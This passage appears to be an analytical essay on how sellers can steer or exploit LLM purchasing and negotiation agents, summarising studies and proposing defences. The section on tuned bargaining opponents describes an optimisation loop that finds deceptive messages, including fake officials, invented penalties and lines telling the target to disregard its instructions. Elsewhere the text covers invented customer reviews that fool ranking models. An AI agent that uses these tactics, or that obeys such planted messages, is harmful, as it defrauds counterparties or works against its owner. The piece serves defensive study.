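The experiment seldom raised a price by more than 80%, so the largest figures go beyond most of the data, but they are still big enough to matter to a seller. On a marketplace, the wholesaler can't award itself a badge, but it can often pay for a prominent place labelled "Sponsored". By these estimates, moving from the bottom row to a sponsored place in the top row would offset a 96% higher price with Claude and 64% with GPT-4.1, but only 4% with Gemini.

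Position and badges still influenced the models' choices when the models received the products as a plain list of data instead of a screenshot. Telling them not to be influenced by position made no significant difference for Claude or GPT-4.1. It weakened some of Gemini's position effects but strengthened its preference for the third column.

A further instruction to prioritise price had a larger effect, making the models three to six times as sensitive to price and removing nearly all the value of the "Overall Pick" badge, although some position effects remained. A purchasing agent with a tight budget may therefore respond much less to a badge than a copy with no particular instructions would.

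### Rewriting a listing

Most sellers can change their own product descriptions. To measure how much this helps them, Allouah and colleagues had each model buy from the same eight products 200 times, changing only the products' positions. They then picked a random product that had sold at least once and gave GPT-4.1 that product's features, a screenshot of the page and the sales of every product. GPT-4.1 proposed a new title, under instructions not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. The researchers then repeated the 200 purchases with the new title and the same product arrangements.

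On average, one rewrite raised the product's market share by 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The change was not significant in 75% of the combinations of category and model. The other 25% showed large gains, up to 23.6 points for a phone cover sold to Gemini. For a product with an eighth of the market, even the average gain with GPT-4.1 would increase sales by nearly half.

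One of the larger gains came from retitling a desk mat. The new title moved the mat's material and its non-slip, waterproof surface nearer the front, and called it "large", although the old title already gave its dimensions. The mat's share with GPT-4.1 rose by 21.8 points. This is close to a pure framing effect, because both titles gave a buyer almost the same facts.

A one-in-four chance of a large gain is attractive because the wholesaler can restore the old title if the new one doesn't help, having lost a few sales at most, whereas a failed money pump can leave it with a used chair. However, only one seller changed its title in each of these experiments, and the gains might shrink if every seller did the same.

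### Sales talk and close choices

A seller can also add a persuasive line to its page. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested ten such lines on 17 models in more than 80,000 trials. The lines included a best-seller claim, a recommendation from the review site Wirecutter, and a two-for-one offer. Their software altered the pages of a test shop before the agent read them. The agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put one product in its basket.

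The table shows how many percentage points a line added, on average, to the chance that an agent chose the product. The first column covers pairs with similar but usually different ratings and prices. The second covers pairs with equal ratings, and the researchers altered the pages to make the prices equal too.

| Who chose | Ratings and prices differ | Ratings and prices match |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37 | 56 |
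| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 57 |
| GPT-5 | 13 | 53 |
| o3 | 8 | 48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 10 |
| People | 10 | not tested |

Sales talk had the most effect when the products were otherwise similar, just as a shift in the score gap matters most when the gap is narrow. In the first column, sales talk appears to sway GPT-5 much less than the older GPT-4.1, but in the second it sways the two about equally. A wholesaler whose chair is nearly the same as a rival's could therefore gain a lot from one line of sales talk, even if such lines usually have little effect on the model.

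Some of these lines give the agent real information rather than just framing. Two for the price of one is a discount, and a recommendation from a respected reviewer is evidence of quality. These two kinds of line had the largest effects, so the averages overstate how much empty phrases influence the agents. The comparison with people is rough because it rests on 30 participants who made 50 choices each. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents respond in the same directions as people but often much more strongly. That holds for many of the models, but o3 and Llama 4 Maverick responded no more strongly than people did when ratings and prices differed.

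### What a sentence is worth in money

The wholesaler needs to know how much more it can charge when its page carries a persuasive sentence. It can't learn this from choice rates at equal prices, because two sentences may both win nearly every time even though one would keep winning after a much larger price rise. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured the price rise in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and specifications, and added a sentence to one description. They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26% above the other's, and recorded the premium at which its share of choices fell to half, which they call the sentence's price equivalent.

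Each test used six pairs of headphones or coffee machines, eight price steps and 24 answers per step, and the full study had 113,472 trials. The product with the sentence came first in half of the trials. For GPT-4o, choosing between headphones, the two measures gave very different pictures:

| Sentence | Chosen at equal prices | Price equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% |
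| Neutral factual sentence | about 100% | 2.0% |
| Only a few left | 95% | 1.6% |
| Share of buyers who keep it, compared with share who return it | 72% | 22.3% |

For a $150 chair, 12.9% is about $19 and 1.6% is about $2.40. The last row comes closest to testing framing alone. One product was described as kept by nine in ten buyers, and the other as returned by one in ten. These descriptions are equivalent, but GPT-4o gave up a saving of up to 22% to get the product with the more flattering one. Some other rewordings, such as giving a percentage instead of a fraction, did not affect its choices.

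Endorsements also influenced GPT-4o more when they were relevant. A recommendation from audio experts was worth 1.9% on a coffee machine, compared with 21.6% for one from experts in the right field. This suggests that the model treats an endorsement as evidence, which is sensible if the endorsement is true. The wholesaler can then gain by lying, because the agent doesn't check the claim.

A sentence's price equivalent depends on its pull and on the agent's sensitivity to price. In the simplest case, with the temperature at 1, the score gap in the product's favour is a − b·g, where a is the pull, b is the sensitivity and g is the premium in per cent. The agent chooses the product half the time when g = a/b, so a/b is the price equivalent. If a is 2 and b is 0.2, the agent chooses the product 88% of the time at equal prices, and the sentence is worth a 10% premium. If b doubles, the 88% stays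 the same, but the sentence is worth only a 5% premium.

Models differed in both respects. The second column of this table shows how often each one chose the dearer of two otherwise identical headphones, with no added sentence and a 10% difference in price:

| Model | Chose the dearer one | Best-seller claim | Expert endorsement | Keep or return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 12.9% | 19.8% | 22.3% |
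| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 10.4% | 8.4% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1% | 1.8% | 1.6% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku | 18% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 13.4% | 14.0% | 0% |
| Nova Micro | 44% | over 110% | 1.9% | over 110% |

Nova Micro's figures are very high mostly because price had little effect on its choices. Claude Sonnet's are low partly because it was sensitive to price. It favored products with expert endorsements when prices were equal, but gave up the endorsement for a small saving. Buecheler and colleagues warn against assuming that results for one model apply to another. A wholesaler that measured the value of an expert endorsement on GPT-4o would add about $30 to the price of a $150 chair, but an agent running Claude Sonnet would accept an increase of only about $2.

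The figures are approximate even for one model. The best-seller claim was worth 16.2% to GPT-4o when the product came first and 10.1% when it came second. Rewording the question changed the value of strong claims by up to about 8 percentage points. The ranking of claims was more stable, though one wording swapped two strong claims.

The alternatives also matter. When two products were otherwise identical, GPT-4o almost always rejected the one that cost 10% more. In the mock shop, where the eight products differed, a 10% price rise reduced the odds that GPT-4.1 would buy a product by only about 14%. This helps explain why the "Overall Pick" badge seemed to be worth 65% or more in the mock shop, while the best-seller claim was worth 13%. The wholesaler should therefore test its sentence against the chairs the agent is likely to compare with its own.

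### Bargaining with an opponent tuned for profit

In a negotiation, the counterparty can write a new message after each reply. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, tested what happens when an opponent practises on a particular agent and keeps whatever earns the most. The opponent needs only a copy of the agent to bargain with and a record of its own profits, not a map of the agent's preferences.

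In the main game, two players divide 100 units, and each has a cost of 30. They take turns sending messages and making offers, with at most ten turns in total. A player who receives 60 units gains 30. If they reach no agreement, both gain zero. Any agreement produces a total gain of 40, so if one player gains more than 40, the other has lost money and would have done better to refuse.

The opponent was always GPT-5.2, which started with a simple prompt telling it to maximise its own payoff. A search program wrote three variants of each prompt, tried them against the target, kept the four that earned the most, and repeated this for five rounds. The researchers then ran 20 new games with the original prompt and 20 with the best one. The table gives the average gains, with the last column showing the target's results after a repair described below:

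| Target | Opponent, original prompt | Opponent, tuned prompt | Target, against tuned prompt | Target, with added rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

With the original prompt, the opponent gained about half of the available 40. With the tuned prompt, it gained more than 40 from five of the six targets. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 5 units in every game, although its cost was 30 and it could have refused.

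GPT-5.2 kept the opponent's average gain slightly below 40, apparently by refusing more often than the other targets, but many of the deals it accepted were very bad. The two players' average gains add up to 26, not 40, which suggests that they reached agreement in only 13 of the 20 games. If so, GPT-5.2 lost about 20 units in an average agreement.

Wang and colleagues found similar results in three other games. In one, a buyer who valued a day's use of a computer chip at 80 bargained with a seller whose cost was 40. After tuning, the buyer gained more than 40 on average against five of the six sellers, so those sellers must sometimes have sold at a loss. The tuned opponents also earned more in an auction and in a game about sharing the cost of a project.

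Some of the opponents' tactics were ordinary bargaining, such as starting with an extreme offer, claiming to have a better one elsewhere, or asking for the other side's lowest price. Others were deceptive, such as posing as officials running the exchange, inventing penalties for delay, or misrepresenting how the payoffs worked. Wang and colleagues emphasise that the messages mostly resembled negotiation rather than attempts to break a model's safety rules, but some told the target to disregard its instructions.

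These results are weak evidence about framing in the narrow sense, because an agent that believes a false statement about the rules may be choosing sensibly given that belief. But confidently stated lies misled the targets even though they had read the true rules in their own prompts. Similarly, a purchasing agent that knows its budget could still accept a bad price if the wholesaler persuaded it that a rebate would follow. A real wholesaler that did this might be committing fraud, so sellers who expect to stay in business are less likely to try it.

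The main limitation for predicting live trades is that the researchers tested each opponent in new games but with the same model, prompt and rules they had used to tune it. The results therefore show what an exploiter could achieve with a perfect copy of the deployed agent, including its prompt, but not how much of the profit would remain if the copy had the wrong prompt.

To repair the targets, the researchers selected the games in which each had done worst and had the target model summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules. They put these rules at the start of the target's prompt and ran the same tuned opponent against it. Every target's average gain became positive, as the table shows. Messages that had worked well against the original prompt therefore worked much less well against the same model once its prompt had a few more paragraphs.

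The repaired agents still gained less than 10 of the 40 units on average, while an even split would have given them 20. They may have accepted poor offers or refused many reasonable ones. The opponents also could not adapt to the new rules in this test. Wang and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that most repaired agents held up against newly tuned opponents, although a minority needed further rounds of repair. An exploiter that can't see the added rules would have to adapt during live negotiations, where it can lose a deal with each failed attempt.

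### Other models, other prompts and later versions

An exploiter that doesn't know which model an agent runs can tune its text on one model and hope it works on others. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, tested this with product recommendations. They took the last of ten Amazon search results and added text intended to move it to the top of a model's list. Without the added text, the product never reached the top five.

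For household goods, text tuned on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, put the product first 31% to 34% of the time on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3. Text developed by querying the tested model itself did so 77% to 84% of the time. The tuned text therefore kept only part of its effect on other companies' models.

That comparison also mixes two kinds of text. The text tuned on Llama was a string of near-gibberish, which human raters identified as manipulated 98.5% of the time. The text developed with the tested model was either fluent arguments or invented customer reviews. The raters flagged the reviews only 18% of the time, little more than the 12% for unaltered descriptions. The kind of text may therefore explain as much of the gap as the change of model does. Jin and colleagues also tested a rival method tuned on Llama, which put the product first 41% to 49% of the time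 on the four models.

The desk mat offers a simpler comparison, because all three buying models saw the same new title. GPT-4.1 wrote it using sales data from its own purchases. The title raised the mat's share by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 as the buyer, but by only 5.3 with Claude Sonnet 4 and a statistically insignificant 2.0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Even if the wholesaler identifies the right model, the rest of the prompt can cancel the effect of its description. Cherep and colleagues added a line about the user to six models' prompts. The effect of an expert endorsement nearly disappeared, and sometimes reversed, when the line said that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, but the agents almost always chose the endorsed product when it said that the user valued them highly. In terms of the score gap, w depended on the rest of the prompt. The wholesaler should therefore test a description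 under many plausible prompts and choose one that helps a little under most of them over one that helps a lot under only one.

Results also go out of date. During Allouah and colleagues' study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview slightly favoured the bottom row, but the release clearly favoured the top one. The best-selling lamp and the best-selling toilet paper changed, and some products lost about 25 points of market share, although the shop had not changed. Between early August and late September 2025, the release's preference for the top row grew significantly, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 stayed about the same.

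A preference map therefore needs a date as well as a model name. An update makes the wholesaler's old record obsolete, but the wholesaler can question the new version in the same way as soon as it appears. The wholesaler may not know when each customer switches, since some operators keep an older version for as long as the provider offers it.

A seller with enough traffic can avoid many of these problems by testing on live agents. It shows one description to half of the visiting agents and another to the rest, then keeps the one that sells more. It would need about 800 visits to each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in market share from 12.5% to 17.5%. The live agents already run with their hidden prompts, so the seller doesn't have to guess them. The offline copy is still useful for choosing which two of hundreds of descriptions to test.

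## Whether unpredictability protects the agent

A purchasing agent whose choices change with its prompt is hard to map, and a wholesaler with a bad map can lose money. This suggests that changeable preferences protect the agent's owner. The argument needs four premises:

1. The agent's live choices differ from the choices on the exploiter's map.
2. The exploiter can't cheaply learn the frame of the live choice.
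3. Acting on a wrong guess costs the exploiter money.
4. The exploiter can't set the frame itself.

If any of these is false, the exploiter can get around the problem by using the map as it is, correcting the map, making offers until one works, or supplying a frame in which it knows what the agent will do.

### Different from the map, but still predictable

How far live choices differ from the preferences measured offline depends on the model. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) measured how often 30 models chose a long-term option under eight descriptions of the situation. Some models' rates varied by more than 20 percentage points across the descriptions, while others barely changed.

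A choice can also differ from the map and still be predictable. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) collected open-weight models' choices about city populations, atomic half-lives, jokes and moral dilemmas, varying the wording and the order of the options. Several hidden orderings predicted these choices better than a single one. Salant and Rubinstein's choosers, who have one ordering per frame, would produce the same result. A wholesaler facing such a model can map each ordering separately, and then needs to know only which one applies.

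Random sampling protects the agent even less. If an agent buys the mesh chair 62% of the time, nobody can be sure what it will do with any one offer. But a wholesaler with the right map knows that the agent will refuse about 38% of its offers, and can set its price accordingly.

### Learning the live frame

The wholesaler can infer something about an agent's prompt from its replies. Suppose the wholesaler thinks a customer's agent is equally likely to be restocking an office or cutting costs. It makes the agent two independent offers, neither of which costs it any money. The first is to show the agent a premium range, which the wholesaler's copy of the agent accepts 90% of the time when restocking and 30% of the time when cutting costs. If the live agent accepts, the probability that it is restocking rises to 75%. If it also accepts the second offer, which has the same acceptance rates, the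 probability rises to 90%.

Some hidden settings matter a great deal, though. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations in which two language models, as buyer and seller, agreed on a quantity and a payment. They varied several features of the negotiation, and the patience figures in the prompts, which both sides knew, accounted for 90% of the differences in how the two sides split the gains. A wholesaler that doesn't know the figure in a customer's prompt could badly misjudge the price it can get, so the operator has good reason to keep that figure private.

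How well unpredictability protects an agent also depends on the exploiter's skill. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, had 13 models bargain with a simulated counterpart whose price limit they had to infer from its offers and messages. The leading models closed deals at similar rates but differed in how much of the gain they captured and how accurate their beliefs were. So a prompt that hides a buyer's limit from one wholesaler's software may not hide it from another's.

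### The cost of a wrong guess

The risk of mispredicting the agent deters only exploiters that have to commit money or stock first. A wholesaler running a money pump can lose more than it hoped to gain if the agent refuses a trade halfway through, but it loses almost nothing when the agent refuses an ordinary posted price.

A theory from finance suggests that this deterrent can be strong. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) models two assets that pay the same certain dividend. One has a fixed price. The price of the other depends on demand, and some investors, called noise traders, have randomly mistaken beliefs about its future price. When they push the price too low, an informed investor could buy and wait for it to recover. But the noise traders might become even more pessimistic, and an investor who had to sell before the recovery would lose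 money. Because informed investors dislike risk and can't wait long, they bet too little to correct the price. Noise traders can even earn higher average returns than informed investors by holding more of the asset that their own mistakes make risky.

A wholesaler that buys chairs to run a money pump on the agent takes a similar risk, because the agent's next prompt might make it refuse the trade. But De Long and colleagues' argument applies only when the noise affects the whole market. If mistakes about many small assets are unrelated, informed investors can spread their money across those assets and remove the mispricing.

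The wholesaler can spread its risk across customers. Suppose a scheme earns $5 per customer on average, with a standard deviation of $100. With one customer, the wholesaler is almost as likely to lose money as to make it. With 10,000 customers whose choices vary independently, it expects $50,000 with a standard deviation of $10,000, and a loss is very unlikely. If the results for any two customers have a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about $316,000 and the chance of an overall loss to about 44%. A model update or a news story that reaches every agent could create such a correlation, but details unique to each customer's prompt would not.

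### Who sets the frame

Experiments with listings and bargaining messages have shown that sellers can steer agents with the text they write. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) adds an example from simulated trading. A counterparty called UBS sent messages, some of them requesting trades, to an agent whose trading instructions stayed the same. The agent complied with 5% of the requests when the wording was neutral and 33% when it was about blame. Losses to clients with stop-loss orders, which close a position when the price reaches a set level, rose from $0.76 million to $2.81 million. Each rate comes from only 60 requests in ten simulations, but the 95% intervals, 0–10% and 25–43%, don't overlap.

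Sensitivity to a seller's wording is a problem for the argument because it makes the first premise true and the fourth false. Any protection has to come from sensitivity to text that only the operator writes, such as the task or the budget, which makes the map of the agent's preferences inaccurate without giving the seller any control.

### Which transactions satisfy all four premises

The table assumes a model whose choices do change with its task.

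| Transaction | Live frame hard to learn? | Wrong guess costly? | Frame outside the exploiter's control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product page that many agents visit | No, the seller can test versions on live agents | No | No |
| Negotiation by chat | Partly | Rarely more than a lost sale | No |
| Bets, with all quotes firm before any purchase | No, the quotes reveal the live prices | No | Partly |
| A single attempt at a cycle of swaps | Yes | Yes | Only if offers follow a fixed form |
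| Sealed tender with one bid per seller | Yes | Yes, if the seller has to commit stock first | Yes, if bids follow a fixed form |

A sealed tender comes closest to meeting all the requirements. The operator publishes a form with fields for price, dimensions and delivery date, and accepts one bid from each seller and no messages. A wholesaler that ordered special stock because its offline copy of the agent preferred leather cannot test whether the live agent does too, or argue for leather.

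Even there, secrecy provides most of the protection. An agent with perfectly steady preferences and a private budget would be almost as hard to exploit, because the wholesaler's copy lacks the budget information. Operators can therefore get this protection without making their agents' choices erratic.

### Deliberate randomness

Unpredictability can protect a player who chooses the probabilities for that purpose. Suppose the wholesaler saves $30 by sending a chair with cheaper castors, but loses $90 if the agent inspects the chair and finds out. If the agent inspects a random quarter of deliveries, the wholesaler's expected gain from cheating is 0.75 × $30 − 0.25 × $90, or zero. Game theorists call a rule for choosing at random a mixed strategy. In equilibrium, the opponent gains nothing by knowing the probabilities, so the agent could publish its inspection rate.

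Suppose instead that the agent inspects a delivery only when an informal delivery note makes it suspicious, and that a quarter of notes are informal. It still inspects a quarter of deliveries on average, but the wholesaler can avoid inspection by writing formal notes and keep $30 every time.

Six recent models behaved much more like the second agent in *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026). They played a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes. In equilibrium, the player who wants to match chooses each action half the time, even if one of its own prizes goes up, because its probabilities must keep the opponent indifferent. When the models could reason and that prize was eight times the base amount, they chose the action that could win it in 95% to 99.7% of replies.

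When the two matching prizes were equal, Gemma 4 31B chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies, and the other five models did so nearly every time. Their choices split about evenly between the two actions overall because Foster reversed the order in half of the prompts. An opponent that knew the order could have predicted almost every choice. In all 16 sampled replies from the games with larger prizes, Gemma worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then gave a reason for picking one action, so the problem was not ignorance of the theory.

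A random-number tool helped more than instructions did. When Foster told the models exactly what probabilities to use, their choices were off by an average of 15 to 19 percentage points without the tool and 1 to 3 points with it. In the game, however, the models decided whether to use the tool, and Gemma used it in only 7% of its decisions with larger prizes. Even with the tool available, an opponent could earn about 4% to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff against four of the six models, though it had no measurable advantage against Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna. An earlier study, *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025), found that stronger models moved towards random play when told that it was the equilibrium, but weaker ones stayed predictable whatever the prompt. An operator that wants random inspections should draw the number in its own software and tell the agent the result.

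One defence against doctored images resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes an attack that cut the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero by optimising over the whole distribution of these transformations. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) found that making randomised defences deterministic did not make them less robust.

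Testing sales text under many plausible prompts works on the same principle as that attack.

### What the owner loses without an exploiter

An agent swayed by irrelevant text makes worse purchases even when every seller is honest. Suppose two chairs have the same price, but one is worth $160 to the owner and the other $150. An agent that always takes the first-listed chair picks the worse one half the time if the order is random, which costs the owner an average of $5 per purchase. If one seller in a hundred tried a $60 money pump and half of them succeeded, exploitation would add only 30 cents to that average loss.

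The size of the framing effect limits this loss. If the effect is worth $20 to the agent, it can't make the agent pass over a chair that is more than $20 better. But some measured effects are large. GPT-4o, for example, would pay 22% more when the same return rate was described more flatteringly. On a $150 chair, the owner would lose up to $33, whether or not the seller meant to exploit anyone.

Negotiations can also go badly without a specially tuned opponent. In Liang and Xu's experiment with three groups of models, the least capable group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the most capable. Poor bargaining probably caused this more than framing did, since the prompts gave the formulas for calculating profit. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check, which would catch all of these contracts.

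### Comparing repairs

An operator can reduce these losses in several ways, each of which leaves something for an exploiter to use:

| Repair | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over option orders | Most position effects | Effects of wording and task |
| Putting listings into a standard form | Effects of layout and sales talk | False facts, and effects of the operator's own prompt |
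| Judging related offers together | Most inconsistencies within the group | Inconsistencies with offers outside it |
| Keeping a record across sessions | Repeated losses from the same cycle | The first loss, and inconsistencies between different owners' agents |
| Setting price limits in ordinary code | Payments above the limit | Poor choices below the limit |

The operator's software asks the model about the same two chairs in both orders and averages the score gaps, so equal and opposite position effects cancel. With ten chairs, the software must make ten queries for each chair to appear once in every position. An averaged map can mispredict an agent that sees only one order, but here the agent acts on the average itself.

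Averaging doesn't remove every cycle, and neither does a temperature of zero. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, imagines a model that is uncertain which preference ordering should guide its answer:

| Ordering | Probability |
|---|---|
| A over B over C | 40% |
| B over C over A | 20% |
| C over A over B | 20% |
| C over B over A | 20% |

Adding up the rows gives a 60% chance each of choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. If a model always gives its most likely answer, its choices therefore form a cycle every time. The operator can prevent this by having the model score all three options on one scale and always taking the highest-scoring one.

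A standard form for listings might contain only the price, material, dimensions and warranty. Ordinary code has to fill it in from structured data, because the seller's page could sway a language model that reads it. The form should also leave out unverified endorsements, though this discards some true ones. The form won't remove position effects, which persisted in the mock shop when models received plain data, so the operator should also average over different orderings of the listings.

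Limiting a negotiation to numbers is a similar fix, but it doesn't always help the buyer. Liang and Xu had GPT-5-mini bargain against a copy of itself, and when they removed the written messages, the buyer's share of the gains rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. With Google's mid-tier and most capable models, removing the messages favoured sellers.

When a model judges related offers together, its earlier answers can constrain later ones, which probably explains why models were nearly coherent when they did this in the experiments on bets. A record of earlier answers extends this constraint across sessions. Goldstein compares it with resolute choice, in which someone who has chosen A over B and B over C keeps A when offered C, even though they would otherwise prefer C. The operator's software can enforce a simpler rule and refuse to pay to get back something the agent has just given up. Goldstein also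 suggests that leaving models exploitable could be useful, since people could use money pumps to take resources from a rogue AI. On that view, shorter conversations may be safer, but the owner of a purchasing agent would want longer ones.

Records of its past choices can also make an agent more predictable. When Foster told six models to choose each of two actions half the time and showed them their earlier choices, five of them switched actions from one decision to the next 80% to 99% of the time. A wholesaler facing such an agent could guess that it won't inspect tomorrow if it inspected today.

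Another possible fix is to train the model to be consistent, as Dragonevskiy tried. Andrews proposes similar penalties and cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who found that rewarding accurate forecasts also reduced opportunities for guaranteed profit. But he stresses that a consistent model may still pursue a bad objective. For example, an agent that always overpays for leather by $40 is immune to money pumps but still wastes its owner's money.

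### Prices set by code

The most thorough repair keeps the language model out of pricing altogether. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) describes a system for brokers who pay carriers to move freight. A formula starts with a low offer and raises it towards a target over ten rounds. The increases come early if the gap is narrow and late if it is wide, and the formula never lowers an offer, even if the target changes during the negotiation. A language model can translate between these offers and ordinary messages, but the pricing code never reads what the carrier writes, so blame, flattery and invented deadlines can't change the offer.

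Nguyen and colleagues compared the formula with GPT-OSS 20B, a small open-weight model, which set its own prices. They measured savings as a share of the range between the lowest and highest rates, counting only completed deals:

| Result | Formula | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 64.4% | 69.6% |
| Average savings | 0.690 | 0.642 |
| Offers withdrawn per negotiation | 0 | 2.64 |
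| Deals with hardline carriers | 4.4% | 32.9% |

The difference in the overall deal rate could be chance, but the difference in savings is statistically significant. The formula's main weakness was that it failed to reach deals with carriers that barely moved on price. The loads were synthetic. In a further test, language models ran the carriers, but the broker used message templates instead of a language model, so the experiments don't show how often a model would misread a carrier's price and pass the wrong number to the code.

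### Steady agents and their reservation prices

Most of these repairs also make the wholesaler's map more accurate. If an agent ignores order, wording and sales talk, a copy with the same repairs will usually make the same choices. The wholesaler finds fewer cycles to exploit, but it can more easily find the agent's reservation price, the most the agent will pay. If that price is fixed between $100 and $200, seven yes-or-no questions to the copy narrow it to a range of less than a dollar.

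Variation makes this search slower. *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018) describes a result by Kleinberg and Leighton about a seller learning what to charge T buyers in turn. If each buyer's valuation is a random draw from an unknown distribution, no method can guarantee that the seller's total loss, compared with charging the best price from the start, stays below the order of √T. The loss per buyer can still shrink as T grows, so a seller with many buyers will get close to the best price, though one with few may never find it.

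A wholesaler earns less from an agent whose price limit varies, even if the wholesaler knows the distribution of limits, but the owner gains little. Suppose a chair is worth $150 to the owner and costs the wholesaler $80. If the agent always accepts prices up to $150, the wholesaler charges $150 and takes the whole gain of $70. Suppose instead that the agent's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $100 to $200, and the wholesaler can make one offer. Its best price is $140, which the agent accepts 60% of the time. The wholesaler's expected profit falls by $34 to $36, but the owner's expected gain is only $6. The other $28 is lost because 40% of attempts end without a sale.

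A fixed limit of $116 would give the wholesaler the same $36 and the owner $34. A varying limit is also dangerous if it is redrawn each time the wholesaler makes an offer. If the wholesaler could make ten offers at $190, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one was accepted, and the owner would then lose $40 on every chair. With a fixed limit, however, the sale would fall through if the wholesaler's costs turned out to be above $116.

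The freight formula is also predictable, with a similar limit on what carriers can gain from it. In the larger test without language models, it saved 0.813 of the range against carriers that lowered their demands steadily, but 0.666 against carriers that held out until the last few rounds. On a load with rates from $1,800 to $2,400, the carriers that held out would get about $88 more than those that lowered their demands steadily. Even carriers that knew the formula perfectly could not get more than the target.

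An agent's steadiness can also help others predict who will do well in a negotiation before it starts. When Liang and Xu had each model bargain against a copy of itself, buyers captured on average 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. A wholesaler that knows which company made a customer's model could adjust its opening price accordingly.

An operator can be consistent and still keep its limit private. If the code sets the limit from the owner's budget and rival quotes, the wholesaler can question its copy indefinitely without finding the number. It can still test the live agent with a series of offers, unless each seller is allowed only one final offer. The wholesaler then has to price its chair without seeing its competitors' quotes.
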